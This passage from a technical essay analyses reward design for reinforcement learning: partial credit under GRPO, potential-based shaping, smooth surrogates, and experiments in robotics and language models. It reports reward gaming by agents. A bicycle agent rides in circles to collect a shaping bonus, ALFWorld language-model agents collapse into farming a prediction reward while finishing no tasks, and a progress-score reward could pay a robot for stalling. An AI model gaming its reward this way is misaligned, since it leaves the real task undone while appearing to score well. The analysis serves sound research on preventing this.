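| B | 0 | 0.6 |

The binary reward ranks A above B, but partial credit reverses the order because B always clears six of the ten thresholds that make up the share of tests passed.

The same rollouts can therefore push a model in opposite directions, depending on the reward. Suppose a GRPO group contains four A attempts and four B attempts, and one of the A attempts succeeds. With binary rewards, the advantages add up to +1.5 for the A attempts and −1.5 for the B attempts. With the share of tests passed as the reward, they add up to −2.0 for A and +2.0 for B, so the update makes B more likely even though it never succeeds.

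Cubing the share corrects the ranking, because 0.6³ = 0.216 is less than 0.3. But passing a third test then adds only 0.019 to the reward instead of 0.1, which is the same trade-off as with width.

Another option is to keep the full reward for success and give failures only a tenth of their partial credit, so B earns 0.06. This corrects the ranking of the average rewards, but GRPO can undo the correction. In a group with no successes, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor of a tenth, and B's attempts get the same advantages as before. If A succeeded only 10% of the time, all four A attempts in a group would fail 66% of the time. GRPO would then favour B on average, even though A's average reward is higher (0.10 against 0.06).

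Discarding groups with no successes avoids this, if the filter is based on success. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) examines training software that lets developers choose which score the filter uses. If that score includes partial credit, groups of failures no longer have uniform scores, so they stay in the training data. The paper also cites work in which a continuous length penalty on incorrect answers made GRPO training collapse. The remedy in that work was to adjust only the rewards of correct answers.

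### The bicycle that rode in circles

Designers can also add rewards for progress during an attempt. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. According to their account, quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It earned a reward during the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing during the rest.

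Klassen illustrates the problem with four positions in a row. Each move subtracts 1 point, and reaching the goal from the last position earns 100. A bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal makes a forward move worth +2, while a backward move still loses 1. An agent that moves back and forth gains 1 point every two moves, so it can eventually collect more than 100 without reaching the goal.

The remedy is to take the bonus back when the agent retreats. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, assign each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an additional reward of

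F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

γ is the discount factor, so a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ. With γ = 1 and potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for Klassen's four positions, a forward move earns +2 and a backward move earns −4. Going forward and back now earns a total of −2, the same as without shaping.

### Why the best policy stays the same

Adding up the shaping rewards over a rollout that visits states s₀, s₁, …, s_T gives

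Σₜ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes, as *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) shows term by term. If final states have a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent's actions don't affect this term, so shaping shifts every policy's expected return from s₀ by the same amount and keeps their ranking. The guarantee therefore covers near-optimal policies as well as the best one.

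Ng and colleagues also prove a converse: without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive constant, can make a worse policy optimal. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that even a bonus given once for a milestone can change which rollouts are best, and that bonuses given at every step can favour longer episodes.

The potential must be 0 at the end of the task. Let Φ be the share of tests that the coding agent's current code passes, starting from 0, and let γ = 1. If policy B fixes three tests and then three more, it earns 0.3 twice. Setting the final potential to 0 subtracts 0.6 when B submits the patch, so its total is 0, the same as its binary reward. Without this subtraction, its total is the share of tests passed, and B again scores higher than A. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) attributes this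 correction for tasks that end to work by Grzes in 2017. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that when a model learns the potential from data, designers must impose the condition explicitly, because learning doesn't guarantee it.

The discount in the shaping formula must also match the one used to add up rewards. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states this condition. If shaping uses γ = 0.99 but the total is undiscounted, each step subtracts 1% of the current potential from the total. If the potential is the fraction of tests passed, an agent whose code passes six of ten tests for 100 steps loses 0.6, which could lead it to submit too early.

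### Why shaping cannot break a tie between totals

*HarnessMDP* (2026) proves that potential-based shaping shifts every policy's average reward by the same constant, so the best policy stays the same. For the same reason, shaping can't help GRPO learn from a group of rollouts with identical rewards when GRPO scores rollouts by their totals. All rollouts in a group start from the same state s₀, so without discounting, and with a final potential of 0, shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to every total. Subtracting the group's mean removes such a shared term, as *Search-G1* (2026) points out, so a group of eight failures still produces no update.

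*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes the same limitation outside GRPO. If only the goal earns a reward, this kind of shaping leaves all failed episodes with equal returns, so the returns don't show which episode came closest to the goal. The paper allows non-zero final potentials to speed up learning, but this removes the guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

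Safe shaping can still help an algorithm that credits steps separately. In the earlier 20-dial lock, let Φ be 1 while every dial set so far is right, and 0 after a mistake or at the end. The first wrong dial earns −1 and every other step earns 0, including the last step of a success, where the reward of 1 cancels the drop in Φ. The total is 0 for a success and −1 for a failure, so all the attempts in a group of failures still have the same total. But an algorithm that scores each dial by the reward at that step learns from every failed attempt which dial went wrong first.

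This Φ is the best expected future reward from each state. Klassen notes that it makes learning easy, because the best action then earns 0 on average and any worse action earns less. Computing it exactly means solving the task in advance, so practical methods approximate it. *PGPO* (2026), for example, estimates potentials from groups of rollouts that pass through the same state, then uses the change in potential at each step to set that step's advantage.

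Some older algorithms store a Q-value, an estimate of future reward, for each action in each state. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that for several of these algorithms, shaping leads to the same updates as using the potential to set the initial Q-values. Shaping therefore helps them by improving their initial estimates. GRPO stores no Q-values, so shaping can't help it in this way.

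### Step rewards under group normalisation

Crediting steps separately introduces another risk if the algorithm divides by the spread of the step rewards. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language-model agents on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. At each step, the agent predicted features of its next observation, and a program scored the prediction between 0 and 1. The agent received a reward of 10 for completing the task, plus an extra reward of 0.1 times the change in this score at each step.

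These prediction rewards telescope, so they change a rollout's total by at most 0.1. But Wang's version of GRPO pooled up to 200 steps from four rollouts and divided by the standard deviation of their rewards. When all four rollouts failed, nearly all the variation came from the prediction rewards, and the division magnified them into advantages with magnitudes of 5 to 9. Making the prediction rewards ten times smaller didn't help, because the division cancelled the change.

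With a 4-billion-parameter model, success fell to about 1%, compared with 49.5% for ordinary GRPO. The collapsed agents predicted their observations perfectly, used all 50 steps and completed no tasks. When Wang subtracted the mean but no longer divided by the standard deviation, success recovered to 51.6%. The same algorithm reached 52.6% without the prediction reward, so the reward did not measurably help even when it was harmless.

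Wang also replaced the prediction scores with random numbers that had the same variance but that the agent couldn't influence. Success dropped to 23.4%, but training did not collapse. Magnified noise was therefore harmful by itself, but the complete collapse occurred with a reward that the agent could learn to collect. The potential-based guarantee didn't cover Wang's prediction reward, because the potential depended on the agent's own predictions and not only on the state.

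### Surrogates that err on one side

When a replacement reward can't be exact, a designer may be able to choose the direction of its errors. *Constrained Stochastic Policy Targeting under Heterogeneous Partial Interference* (Dal Torrione, Park and Forastiere, 2026) studies how to assign treatments such as cash transfers to families. The goal is to treat as few people as possible while keeping an average outcome u, such as school attendance, at or above a target T. The objective to be minimized is the average treatment probability, plus a penalty C₀, larger than 1, if u falls below T.

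Here the jump is a genuine obstacle to gradient methods, because the penalty applies an indicator after the averaging, so nothing smooths it. Dal Torrione and colleagues replace that indicator with a smooth curve that equals 1 up to T and falls to 0 at T + ε:

1 − 2(u − T)²/ε² for the first half of the descent

2(T + ε − u)²/ε² for the second half

The curve is never below the indicator, so every policy that misses the target still receives a penalty of at least C₀. A policy that reaches T + ε receives no penalty, and its treatment cost is at most 1. If such a policy exists, the best policy under the surrogate must meet the target, though it may treat more people than necessary. This guarantee assumes exact averages. When the averages are estimated from data, a policy that misses the target can still look acceptable.

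The best width ε depends on the amount of data. The curve's steepest slope is 2/ε, so a narrow curve magnifies sampling errors. With N groups of people, such as households, this error is proportional to 1/(ε√N), while the approximation error is proportional to ε under mild conditions. Balancing the two gives a width proportional to N^(−1/4), so halving the width requires 16 times as much data. The paper proves a faster rate, √(log N / N), if some policy can exceed the target by some margin.

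A replacement that never exceeds the binary success reward is the cautious choice, because its average never exceeds the success probability p. An average of 0.8 therefore guarantees a success probability of at least 0.8. One such replacement is a ramp that rises from 0 at the threshold to 1 some distance beyond it. If a replacement of this kind is also never negative, it must give every failure 0, so it can't rank one failure above another. Levy and Ermon's smooth functions give near misses some credit, so they exceed the binary reward on those attempts.

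### Conditions for a safe replacement

Any total score that gives different failures different scores will change which policy is best on some task. Suppose success scores 1, one kind of failure scores a, and a worse kind scores b. A policy that always produces the better failure averages a. A policy that succeeds with probability q and otherwise produces the worse failure averages q + (1 − q)b, which is lower than a whenever q is below (a − b)/(1 − b). In the ten-test example this threshold is 0.6, so policy A would have to succeed more than 60% of the time to outrank a policy that never succeeds.

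Preserving the optimal policies is easier for a particular task, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that do so. If some available policy always solves the task, and success scores 1 while every failure scores less, then only policies that always succeed can average 1, so partial credit leaves the best policies unchanged. The reversal between A and B can therefore occur only if no available policy reliably passes all ten tests.

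If the best achievable success probability p* is below 1, capping partial credit limits how far the replacement reward can lower the success probability. Suppose successes score 1 and failures score between 0 and m, where m < 1. A policy with success probability p then averages at least p and at most p + m(1 − p). The best policy under the replacement must average at least p*, so its success probability is at least (p* − m)/(1 − m). With p* = 0.9, this lower bound is 0.8 for m = 0.5, but 0 for m = 0.9, the most that a failed patch can earn on ten tests.

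| Replacement | Condition | Effect on the best policy | Can break a tie among failures' totals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | Fixed potential, matching discount, final potential of 0 | Unchanged | No |
| Partial credit | Some policy always succeeds and every failure scores below 1 | Unchanged | Yes |
| Partial credit of at most m | Best success probability is p* | Succeeds with probability at least (p* − m)/(1 − m) | Yes |
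| Smooth band around the success set | No policy lands in the band with probability above δ | Loses at most δ | Only for failures in the band |

The same results apply to the average success probability over a set of tasks, but the condition in the second row then requires a single policy that solves every task. The conditions also assume that training maximises the average reward, which GRPO may not do because it divides by the standard deviation.

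Even when partial credit leaves the best policy unchanged, training may not find it. The program-rewriting model learned to copy its input although a better policy was available under the same graded reward. One precaution is to remove the extra reward partway through training, but the timing matters. In Wang's experiments, an agent whose prediction reward faded out during an early period of improvement finished with a success rate of 40.1%. With a slower fade, the success rate began to fall before the reward was gone and never recovered.

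## Experiments in simulated control and robotics

If a jump in the reward harms learning anywhere, it should do so in simulated control, where many algorithms differentiate through the simulator or a learned value function.

### Gradients through contact

A physics simulator written in differentiable code can calculate how a slight change in a robot's action alters the outcome, so the pathwise estimator can be used. In 2022, Suh and colleagues compared it with the score-function estimator on small tasks that involve contact between objects. They applied both estimators to the same objective, the average outcome under random noise in the actions, so the problem was equally hard for both.

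| Task | What is abrupt or steep | Pathwise estimator | Score-function estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw a ball past a wall | The ball hits or clears the wall | Stalls where the outcome is flat | Finds the optimum |
| Hit a pivoting bar with a ball | The ball hits or misses the bar | Overshoots into missing and never recovers | Settles at a safe optimum |
| Push a block, soft contact | Nothing | Better | Worse |
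| Push a block, stiff contact | The contact force rises steeply | Worse | Better |
| Move one object by friction against another | Contact or sliding changes suddenly | Improves quickly, then deteriorates | Succeeds |
| Bounce a ball off a paddle to a target | The paddle hits or misses the ball | Misses many balls | Succeeds |

The objectives in these tasks are distances and momentum, which give plenty of graded information about each attempt, so the jumps come from the physics. The pathwise estimator still failed on four of the five tasks with abrupt changes or steep forces, and did worse on the fifth. This is good evidence that a jump can harm a pathwise method even when rewards are not sparse.

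The two pushing tasks differ only in the stiffness of the spring that models contact (10 in one and 1,000 in the other). The force is continuous in both, but a different estimator does better in each, so continuity alone doesn't make pathwise gradients useful.

Suh and colleagues also combined the estimators as αg₁ + (1 − α)g₀, where g₁ is the pathwise estimate, g₀ is the score-function estimate and α is between 0 and 1. A common choice of α, called inverse-variance weighting, favours whichever estimate varies less:

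α = Var(g₀) / (Var(g₀) + Var(g₁))

Setting α from the measured variances can fail badly near a jump. In the earlier example, with a ramp of width 0.001, the variance of a single rollout's estimate was 242 for the pathwise estimator and 0.34 for the score-function estimator, so the correct α is about 0.001. But in 79% of batches of 1,000 rollouts, no rollout lands on the ramp. Every pathwise estimate in such a batch is zero, so the measured variance is also zero and α becomes 1, which makes the combined estimate zero. To prevent this, Suh and colleagues reduce α when the two estimates differ by more than a chosen tolerance.

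Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) reran these tests in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* and added plain inverse-variance weighting to the comparison. Plain weighting stalled on the friction task (15 runs with different random seeds) and the paddle task (4 runs), while the version with a tolerance kept improving. This confirms that the bias exists and can stop learning.

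In the stiff pushing task, the corrected methods produced values of α close to those of plain inverse-variance weighting over 20 seeds, although Onoda and colleagues had expected biased gradients. The steep force had made the pathwise gradients noisy, and weighting by variance was enough to handle the noise.

The tolerance also proved hard to set in the rerun, where it ranged from 0.005 to 100 million across the tasks. With only 3 rollouts per update on soft pushing, the method fell back on the score-function estimator, although the policy learned faster with the pathwise estimator.

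Onoda and colleagues replaced the tolerance with a check on whether the sampled slopes can account for the sampled outcomes. If f is the outcome and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the method uses pathwise gradients only when, apart from an allowance for sampling error,

variance of the slopes ≥ 2(1 − c) Var(f)/σ² − 2 × (average slope)²

For a quadratic function, the two sides are equal at c = 0, and a larger c allows greater departures from a quadratic. Suppose f is a binary reward with a success probability of 0.5, σ = 1 and c = 0.3. Every slope is 0, so the left side is 0, while the right side is 1.4 × 0.25 = 0.35. The check fails, so the method uses the score-function estimator alone. With c fixed at 0.3, the method did about as well as the older one or better on all the tasks, and any value from 0.1 to 0.9 gave nearly the same results on the optimisation problems.

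### Bias and variance on standard robot tasks

The small tasks were designed to contain jumps, so they can't show how often jumps are the main obstacle in ordinary robot learning. To study that, Onoda and colleagues used three standard benchmarks: CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), Hopper (a one-legged robot) and Ant (a four-legged one). They made ground contact 50 times stiffer than usual for Hopper and 10 times stiffer for Ant, to make any bias more likely to appear.

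Onoda and colleagues tested the method of Suh and colleagues on Hopper and Ant with tolerances from 10 to 1 million, and none consistently beat plain inverse-variance weighting. If bias were limiting performance, some tolerance should have done so. Finer control of variance did help. A variant by Onoda and colleagues, which calculates a separate α for each time step and each component of the action, achieved the highest returns on both robots. The score-function estimator alone outperformed the pathwise estimator alone on Hopper, and both did poorly alone on Ant.

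With the usual contact stiffness, plain inverse-variance weighting already learned reliably, and the finer version did as well or slightly better. The results appear only as learning curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to state exactly. The benchmarks use stiff springs instead of true discontinuities. They show that correcting for near-jumps in the dynamics is often unnecessary, but their rewards are graded, so they don't test a binary reward.

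### A gate bonus without a derivative

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ABPT*, studied jumps in the reward itself. They trained simulated quadrotor drones on four tasks, with five seeds each. The rewards for hovering and for tracking a moving target were fully differentiable. The landing reward included a constant bonus for success, and the racing reward included one for passing through a gate.

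In drone racing, the reward combines a gate bonus with terms that depend on quantities such as the distance to the gate and the drone's speed. Backpropagation through time, a pathwise method that differentiates through the whole flight, can use the gradients of those terms. But the gate bonus is constant whenever the drone receives it, so its derivative is zero. The bonus therefore contributes nothing to the update, and the drone learns as if it didn't exist.

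Backpropagation did worst of the four methods on racing. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses sampled rewards without differentiating them, learned the task well. The order reversed on hovering and tracking, where PPO reached the lowest final reward. The bonus barely hurt backpropagation on landing, because the differentiable terms already led the drone to the right place. Losing a reward's derivative therefore matters most when the remaining terms don't lead to success alone.

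Racing is also harder than hovering, which weakens the comparison between the tasks. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in a further test by blocking the derivatives of some terms in the fully differentiable hovering reward, without changing the reward's values. Training then produced noticeably different network parameters. The missing derivatives were enough to misdirect training, even though the reward was as smooth as before and had no jumps.

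Their remedy averages the pathwise gradient with the gradient of a learned value function. The value function learns from all the rewards the drone receives, including the bonus for passing the gate, so its slope can reflect the chance of passing. With this change, a bonus for varied actions, and restarts from previously visited states, the method outperformed PPO on racing. Removing the value gradient clearly reduced performance on landing and racing. Li and colleagues warn that the method may still fail if non-differentiable terms dominate the reward, and they recommend smooth terms where possible. That recommendation is sound for pathwise training, but their PPO results give no reason to extend it to methods that, like PPO, only sample.

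### Following the slope of a learned value

The drone result is compatible with Na and Lee's complaint that a learned value gives poor gradients when rewards come in steps, because the two methods choose actions differently. Li and colleagues' value function predicts the results of a policy that samples its actions, and averaging over those actions can smooth out a jump in the reward. Na and Lee start from DDPG, whose policy outputs a single action.

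DDPG updates its policy using the slope of its critic's predicted value with respect to the action, but the critic is trained only to predict the value accurately. With a smooth reward, a critic that predicts values roughly correctly usually gets the slope roughly right too. With a step reward, the slope comes largely from small fitting errors. In Na and Lee's toy task, the predictions of DDPG's critic varied irregularly across the range of actions, and their slopes were noisy.

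Their alternative samples actions ã around the policy's choice a, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and estimates the direction of improvement as

E[(ã − a) Q(ã)] / σ²

where Q is the critic's prediction. This is the score-function formula with the critic in place of the reward. They also include the noise when training the critic, so Q predicts the results of acting with noise from the next step onwards.

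Suppose the toy reward is 1 for actions between 0.45 and 0.55 and 0 elsewhere, the critic is exact, and σ = 0.2. At a = 0.2, the true slope of the reward is 0, but the smoothed slope is 0.48. At a = −0.5, the smoothed slope is only 0.00002, because only about one sampled action in a million lands in the interval. Smoothing removes the dependence on the critic's slope, but it helps little when the noise rarely produces a successful action.

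Na and Lee tested both methods on seven standard control tasks, each with its usual reward and with a stepped version of that reward. With stepped rewards, the smoothed method had a higher average return over five seeds on six of the seven tasks. The return rose from 12.5 to 79.5 on Walker2d, a two-legged robot. On HalfCheetah it rose only from 1,599 to 1,698, with standard deviations of 350 and 224. On Humanoid, smoothing reduced the return from 580 to 144.

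With the usual rewards, plain DDPG did better on five of the seven tasks. This is what we would expect if stepped rewards damage DDPG's gradients. But smoothing made its largest difference on a double pendulum task with its usual reward, where it raised the return from 280 to 9,343. The method must therefore do something besides compensating for jumps in the reward, perhaps stabilising the critic. Na and Lee also chose the smoothing settings after a sensitivity analysis and kept DDPG's other settings the same for both methods, so the comparison may slightly favour smoothing.

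### An auction with a winning threshold

In the auctions of Kumar and colleagues, the policy samples its bids and the algorithm uses the resulting rewards, so the jump in reward causes no pathwise bias, but training still failed often. Each episode repeats the earlier example five times, with an item worth 10, a competing bid of 5 and a winner who pays their own bid, so the highest possible total is close to 25. Bids start with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the learner wins from the start but makes no profit and has to learn to bid less.

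Many runs learned this, went too far, and lost every auction, a failure Kumar and colleagues call zero collapse. With REINFORCE and a fixed learning rate of 10⁻⁷, all three seeds improved briefly and then collapsed. At 10⁻⁶, two collapsed and the third stayed at a low reward, and at 10⁻⁵ none reached a useful reward. Subtracting a learned baseline from the rewards did not change these outcomes. An actor–critic method, which learns to predict future reward, improved substantially at a learning rate of 10⁻⁸ before all three seeds collapsed. At 10⁻⁹ it learned slowly and had not collapsed after 500 rounds of training.

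Kumar and colleagues tried two main remedies. One capped how far each update could move the network's parameters. The other changed the policy network's output activation from a ReLU, which is exactly 0 for all negative inputs, to softplus, a smooth curve that always has some slope. The table shows the number of runs whose average reward was at least 5 over the last 100 rounds.

| Change to training | REINFORCE | Actor–critic |
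|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 18 | 3 of 9 |
| Softplus output | 15 of 18 | 3 of 9 |
| Capped updates | 18 of 18 | 6 of 9 |

The rows cover different learning rates, and the runs with capped updates lasted twice as long, so small differences between rows mean little. The contrast for REINFORCE is still large. Both remedies left the reward and its jump unchanged, and most or all runs succeeded with either one.

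The softplus result points to a flat region in the policy network, separate from the reward. When the input to a ReLU output is negative, small changes in the network's parameters do not change its bid. Some collapses may therefore have persisted both because of the lack of reward and because the bid had stopped responding to parameter changes.

No experiment in the paper smooths the reward, so the data don't separate the jump from the flat region below it. A calculation for a single auction helps. If bids have a standard deviation of 0.5, the slope of the average profit with respect to the mean bid is

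5 × (density of bids at 5) − (probability of winning)

The first term comes from the jump, where profit rises from 0 to 5, and it favours higher bids. The second favours lower bids, because the winner pays less. The two balance at a mean bid of about 5.85. Below that, the exact gradient points towards higher bids, away from the losing region. The jump thus supplies the signal that should keep the policy out of that region, and a policy that followed the exact gradient in small steps would not collapse.

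A large or noisy step can still move the mean well below 5. If the mean falls to 3, a bid wins about once in 32,000 attempts. Each round of training contains 250 bids, so a win would occur about once in 126 rounds. At a mean of 2, a win would take about a billion bids. Replacing the jump with a ramp between 4.9 and 5 would hardly change these numbers. With a penalty that grew with the distance below 5, every losing bid would provide useful information, even if the jump remained.

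The flat region therefore explains why the policy can't recover. The jump contributes to the fall because it puts the most profitable bids right next to that region. Results from other initial conditions are consistent with this: 17 of 18 REINFORCE runs earned exactly zero throughout training when the network started without the adjustment that set the mean bid to 10.

The actor–critic method had another problem, which Kumar and colleagues found by examining one run shortly before it collapsed. With two auctions left, a winning bid just above 5 was worth about 15 in future reward, and a losing bid just below 5 was worth about 10. The critic's predictions implied values of −5 and 0, so it ranked the losing bid higher. In this environment the learner pays for each win immediately but receives the value of its wins only at the end of the episode. The critic had learned to predict almost no reward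 at the end, so its estimates included the payment for each win but almost none of the value. This error comes from the delay, and a smoother winning threshold would not correct it. However, this is only one run, and the policy was already losing nearly every auction, so the critic's error may be partly a result of the decline.

### Binary rewards with relabelled goals

Other experiments keep the binary reward and make success more common. The best-known method is hindsight experience replay, from a 2017 paper of that name by Andrychowicz and colleagues. The policy receives a goal as part of its input, such as a target position for a box. If the robot pushes the box to the wrong place, the algorithm stores the attempt a second time with the box's final position as the goal, so that the attempt counts as a success. The reward is still binary, −1 while the goal is unmet and 0 once it is met,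 but the training data contain many successes.

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested relabelling on a row of n switches that the agent must set to a target pattern by flipping one at a time. An ordinary value-learning algorithm solved the task only up to n = 13, but with relabelling it succeeded up to n = 50. They then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck, and pick up and place an object. With binary rewards, DDPG failed at all three tasks on its own but solved them all with relabelling.

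"Hindsight Experience Replay" tested graded rewards based on the object's distance from its goal. With these, DDPG solved none of the tasks, with or without relabelling. The paper's explanation is that a distance reward differs from the actual condition for success, and that it penalises clumsy early pushes, which can teach the robot not to touch the object at all.

This result is strong evidence against the simple version of the discontinuity explanation, because DDPG is one of the algorithms that a jump should harm most. Relabelling made success common but left the jump in place, and learning went from failure to near-perfect performance. The jump may still have done some harm, since Matheron and colleagues found that DDPG can get stuck on a step reward even when successes are common. The result also doesn't show that graded rewards are worse in general, since a better-designed one might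 have worked.

Relabelling works only when a failed attempt at one goal counts as a success at another. A box that lands in the wrong place has still reached a position that could have been the goal, but a software patch that fails its tests usually doesn't fix another bug in the training set.

A wider spread of actions can also make success more common. In *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Continuous Control Robotics via Heavy-Tailed Policies*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2022) replaced the usual Gaussian noise with Cauchy noise, which produces extreme values far more often. In the earlier threshold example at a distance of 5, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 succeeds about 3 times in 10 million, while Cauchy noise with a scale of 1 succeeds 6.3% of the time with the same reward.

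One of the researchers' test tasks rewards a pendulum only within 2 degrees of a target angle, and another rewards a hopping robot only after it has moved forward by 2 units. They report higher average rewards on all their tasks. But changing the noise alone made training unstable, so they also changed the optimiser to control the variance of its gradient estimates. More extreme actions can also be costly or dangerous on a physical robot.

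### A constant penalty per time step

A very simple reward can still distinguish between successful attempts. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Vasan and colleagues gave a robot −1 at every time step until it reached its goal. An attempt that takes 40 steps scores −40, and one that takes 60 scores −60. Attempts that run out of time all score the same, so this reward does not distinguish failures that came close to the goal from those that did not.

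They found that policies trained this way could outperform policies trained on dense rewards, even on the dense reward itself. On four physical robots, they trained policies from scratch on camera images in two to three hours. The best early predictor of success was how often the untrained policy reached the goal by chance. This fits the theory closely, since the reward has the same form in every task and only the initial success rate differs.

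Robot models trained first on demonstrations can start reinforcement learning with a much higher success rate. *SimpleVLA-RL* (2025) used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure to train a vision–language–action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. After supervised training on one demonstration per task, the model succeeded on about 17% of the long tasks in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Reinforcement learning raised this to about 92%. With the same kind of binary reward, a model that began with no successes on another benchmark made no progress.

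### Density and timing

Molinghen and Lenaerts argue that the density of rewards is an unreliable guide to how difficult a task is. They started with a small maze in which 3 of the 101 transitions earned a reward, then removed up to four unrewarded transitions. This raised the density from 2.97% to 3.09%, yet an agent that moved at random for 200,000 steps reached the exit less often.

The experiment shows that the share of rewarded transitions is a poor measure of difficulty. It does not show that denser rewards reduce success, because the agent did no learning and nobody added any rewards. Density rose only because the maze had fewer unrewarded moves, and the agent probably had fewer ways to reach the exit in time.

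Molinghen and Lenaerts' experiment on delay is more informative about learning. In a grid world, agents must block coloured laser beams so that their teammates can cross. Agents are rewarded for collecting a gem or reaching the exit, but not for crossing a beam, which they must do to finish. Five algorithms, including two designed to discover useful subgoals, struggled with this task over 16 seeds. Molinghen and Lenaerts call such unrewarded but necessary steps zero-incentive dynamics.

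On a smaller map, the researchers added a potential-based reward the first time each agent crossed each beam. Agents with this reward learned a good policy much faster. They then delayed the reward by one to four steps after the crossing, with 30 seeds for each delay. The number of rewards stayed the same, but performance got worse as the delay grew. A reward for an intermediate step can therefore help by arriving soon after the action that earned it. Smoothness played no part, because each reward was a discrete bonus.

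### Progress scores for a robot arm

For most robot tasks, nobody has a ready list of subgoals like the laser crossings. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, obtained intermediate rewards by asking a vision–language model to judge progress from images of an attempt. The model assigns a probability to each grade on a 20-point scale, and their method averages the grades using these probabilities. The result is a continuous score, which they rescale to lie between 0 and 1. The reward at step t is then

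rₜ = (environment's reward) + λρₜ

where ρₜ is the progress score for the attempt up to that step and λ sets its weight.

Kwok and colleagues tested this on one LIBERO task involving a ketchup bottle. They used a pretrained robot model, π₀, and a variant of soft actor–critic, an algorithm that learns a critic from stored attempts. Over five seeds, training with the progress score took about 1.8 times fewer simulator steps to reach any success rate between 20% and 60%. The final success rate was 76% with the progress score and 69% with the sparse reward alone.

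The comparison measures actual task success for both agents, so a robot that only collected progress scores would not look better. But one task is too little to support a general conclusion, and counting simulator steps leaves out the computation needed to run the vision-language model. The sparse reward also worked reasonably well, which suggests that the pretrained model already succeeded often enough to learn from it.

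The bonus rewards the level of progress at every step, whereas potential-based shaping rewards only changes in progress. A robot that holds the bottle just short of its destination would therefore keep getting a high score. If λ is large enough and episodes are long enough, the robot could get more reward by waiting than by finishing, a risk that this test may not reveal.

It's also unclear how well the score measures progress. On 500 recorded robot attempts, it had a rank correlation of 0.966 with the order of the steps. A score that rose at every step would have a correlation of 1, even if the robot achieved nothing. In a similar test on coding agents, the correlation was 0.85 for successful attempts and 0.77 for failed ones, so the score tended to rise in failures as well.

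In other tests, Kwok and colleagues compared continuous scores with whole-number grades. The continuous scores more often identified the better of two attempts, and when averaged over eight evaluations they came closer to human ratings of robot attempts, with a mean error of 0.72 instead of 1.11. But the main training experiment compares the progress score with the sparse reward alone, so the gain on the ketchup task could come from more frequent rewards, earlier rewards, or the vision–language model's ability to recognize progress. A five-level score would also provide all three, so comparing it with the continuous score would show how much smoothness adds.

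## Experiments with language models that rarely or never succeed

If a language model never succeeds at a task, a binary reward gives GRPO no learning signal. In Verma's first serious training run, the reward stayed at exactly 0 for 156 steps because every rollout in every group failed. Graded rewards could help most in this situation because they could still rank the failures. In controlled experiments, some graded rewards have enabled models to learn in such runs, while others have made no difference.

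### Searching a star graph

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, the task of finding paths in star graphs, which have a central node with several separate branches. The prompt lists the edges as pairs of numbers and names the centre and the end of one branch, and the model must write the path between them. For example, if the edges are 81–252, 97–124, 285–182, 97–285, 97–81 and 124–199, the path from 97 to 252 is 97, 81, 252. The reward is 1 for the correct path and 0 for anything else.

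The hard version has ten branches of length ten. A model that picked a branch at random and copied it accurately would succeed on a tenth of its attempts. Qwen never succeeded during training, so choosing the right branch can't have been its only difficulty.

Prakash and Buvanesh tried four algorithms, and none ever earned a reward on the hard version. One was Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Two others, VinePPO and Progress Rewards, give each reasoning step its own credit. VinePPO samples three continuations from just before a step and three from just after it, then credits the step with the change in success rate. Progress Rewards works similarly, but a different policy, called the prover, writes the continuations.

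The step credits failed because they came from the same binary verifier. If every continuation fails both before and after a step, the share of successes is 0 both times, so the credit is also 0. It didn't help to sample more continuations in VinePPO or to run both methods for about five times as long to make up for their slower iterations. Faulty code is unlikely to explain the failures, because all four algorithms learned a version with three branches of length three, where the model started with a success rate of about 20%.

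Prakash and Buvanesh then ran Progress Rewards with provers that could already do the hard task. With the first, which solved about 65% of the hard graphs, roughly 50% of steps received non-zero credit. With the second, which solved about 85%, roughly 60% did. But the model's success rate stayed at zero, and its responses often degenerated into repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers were too different from the model. A step that helps a capable prover finish may not help a model that can't continue from there.

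The fourth algorithm, best-of-N fine-tuning, maximises the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds, which should encourage varied attempts. When every attempt fails, GRPO makes no update, but this algorithm makes the sampled failures less likely. With N = 8, the weight on each failure approaches 7 as the failure rate approaches 1. On graphs with five branches of length five, which Dr. GRPO could learn, these updates caused the model's responses to degenerate. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model stopped the degeneration, but the model still learned nothing. This fits the earlier calculation that avoiding a few failures gives almost no information about how to succeed.

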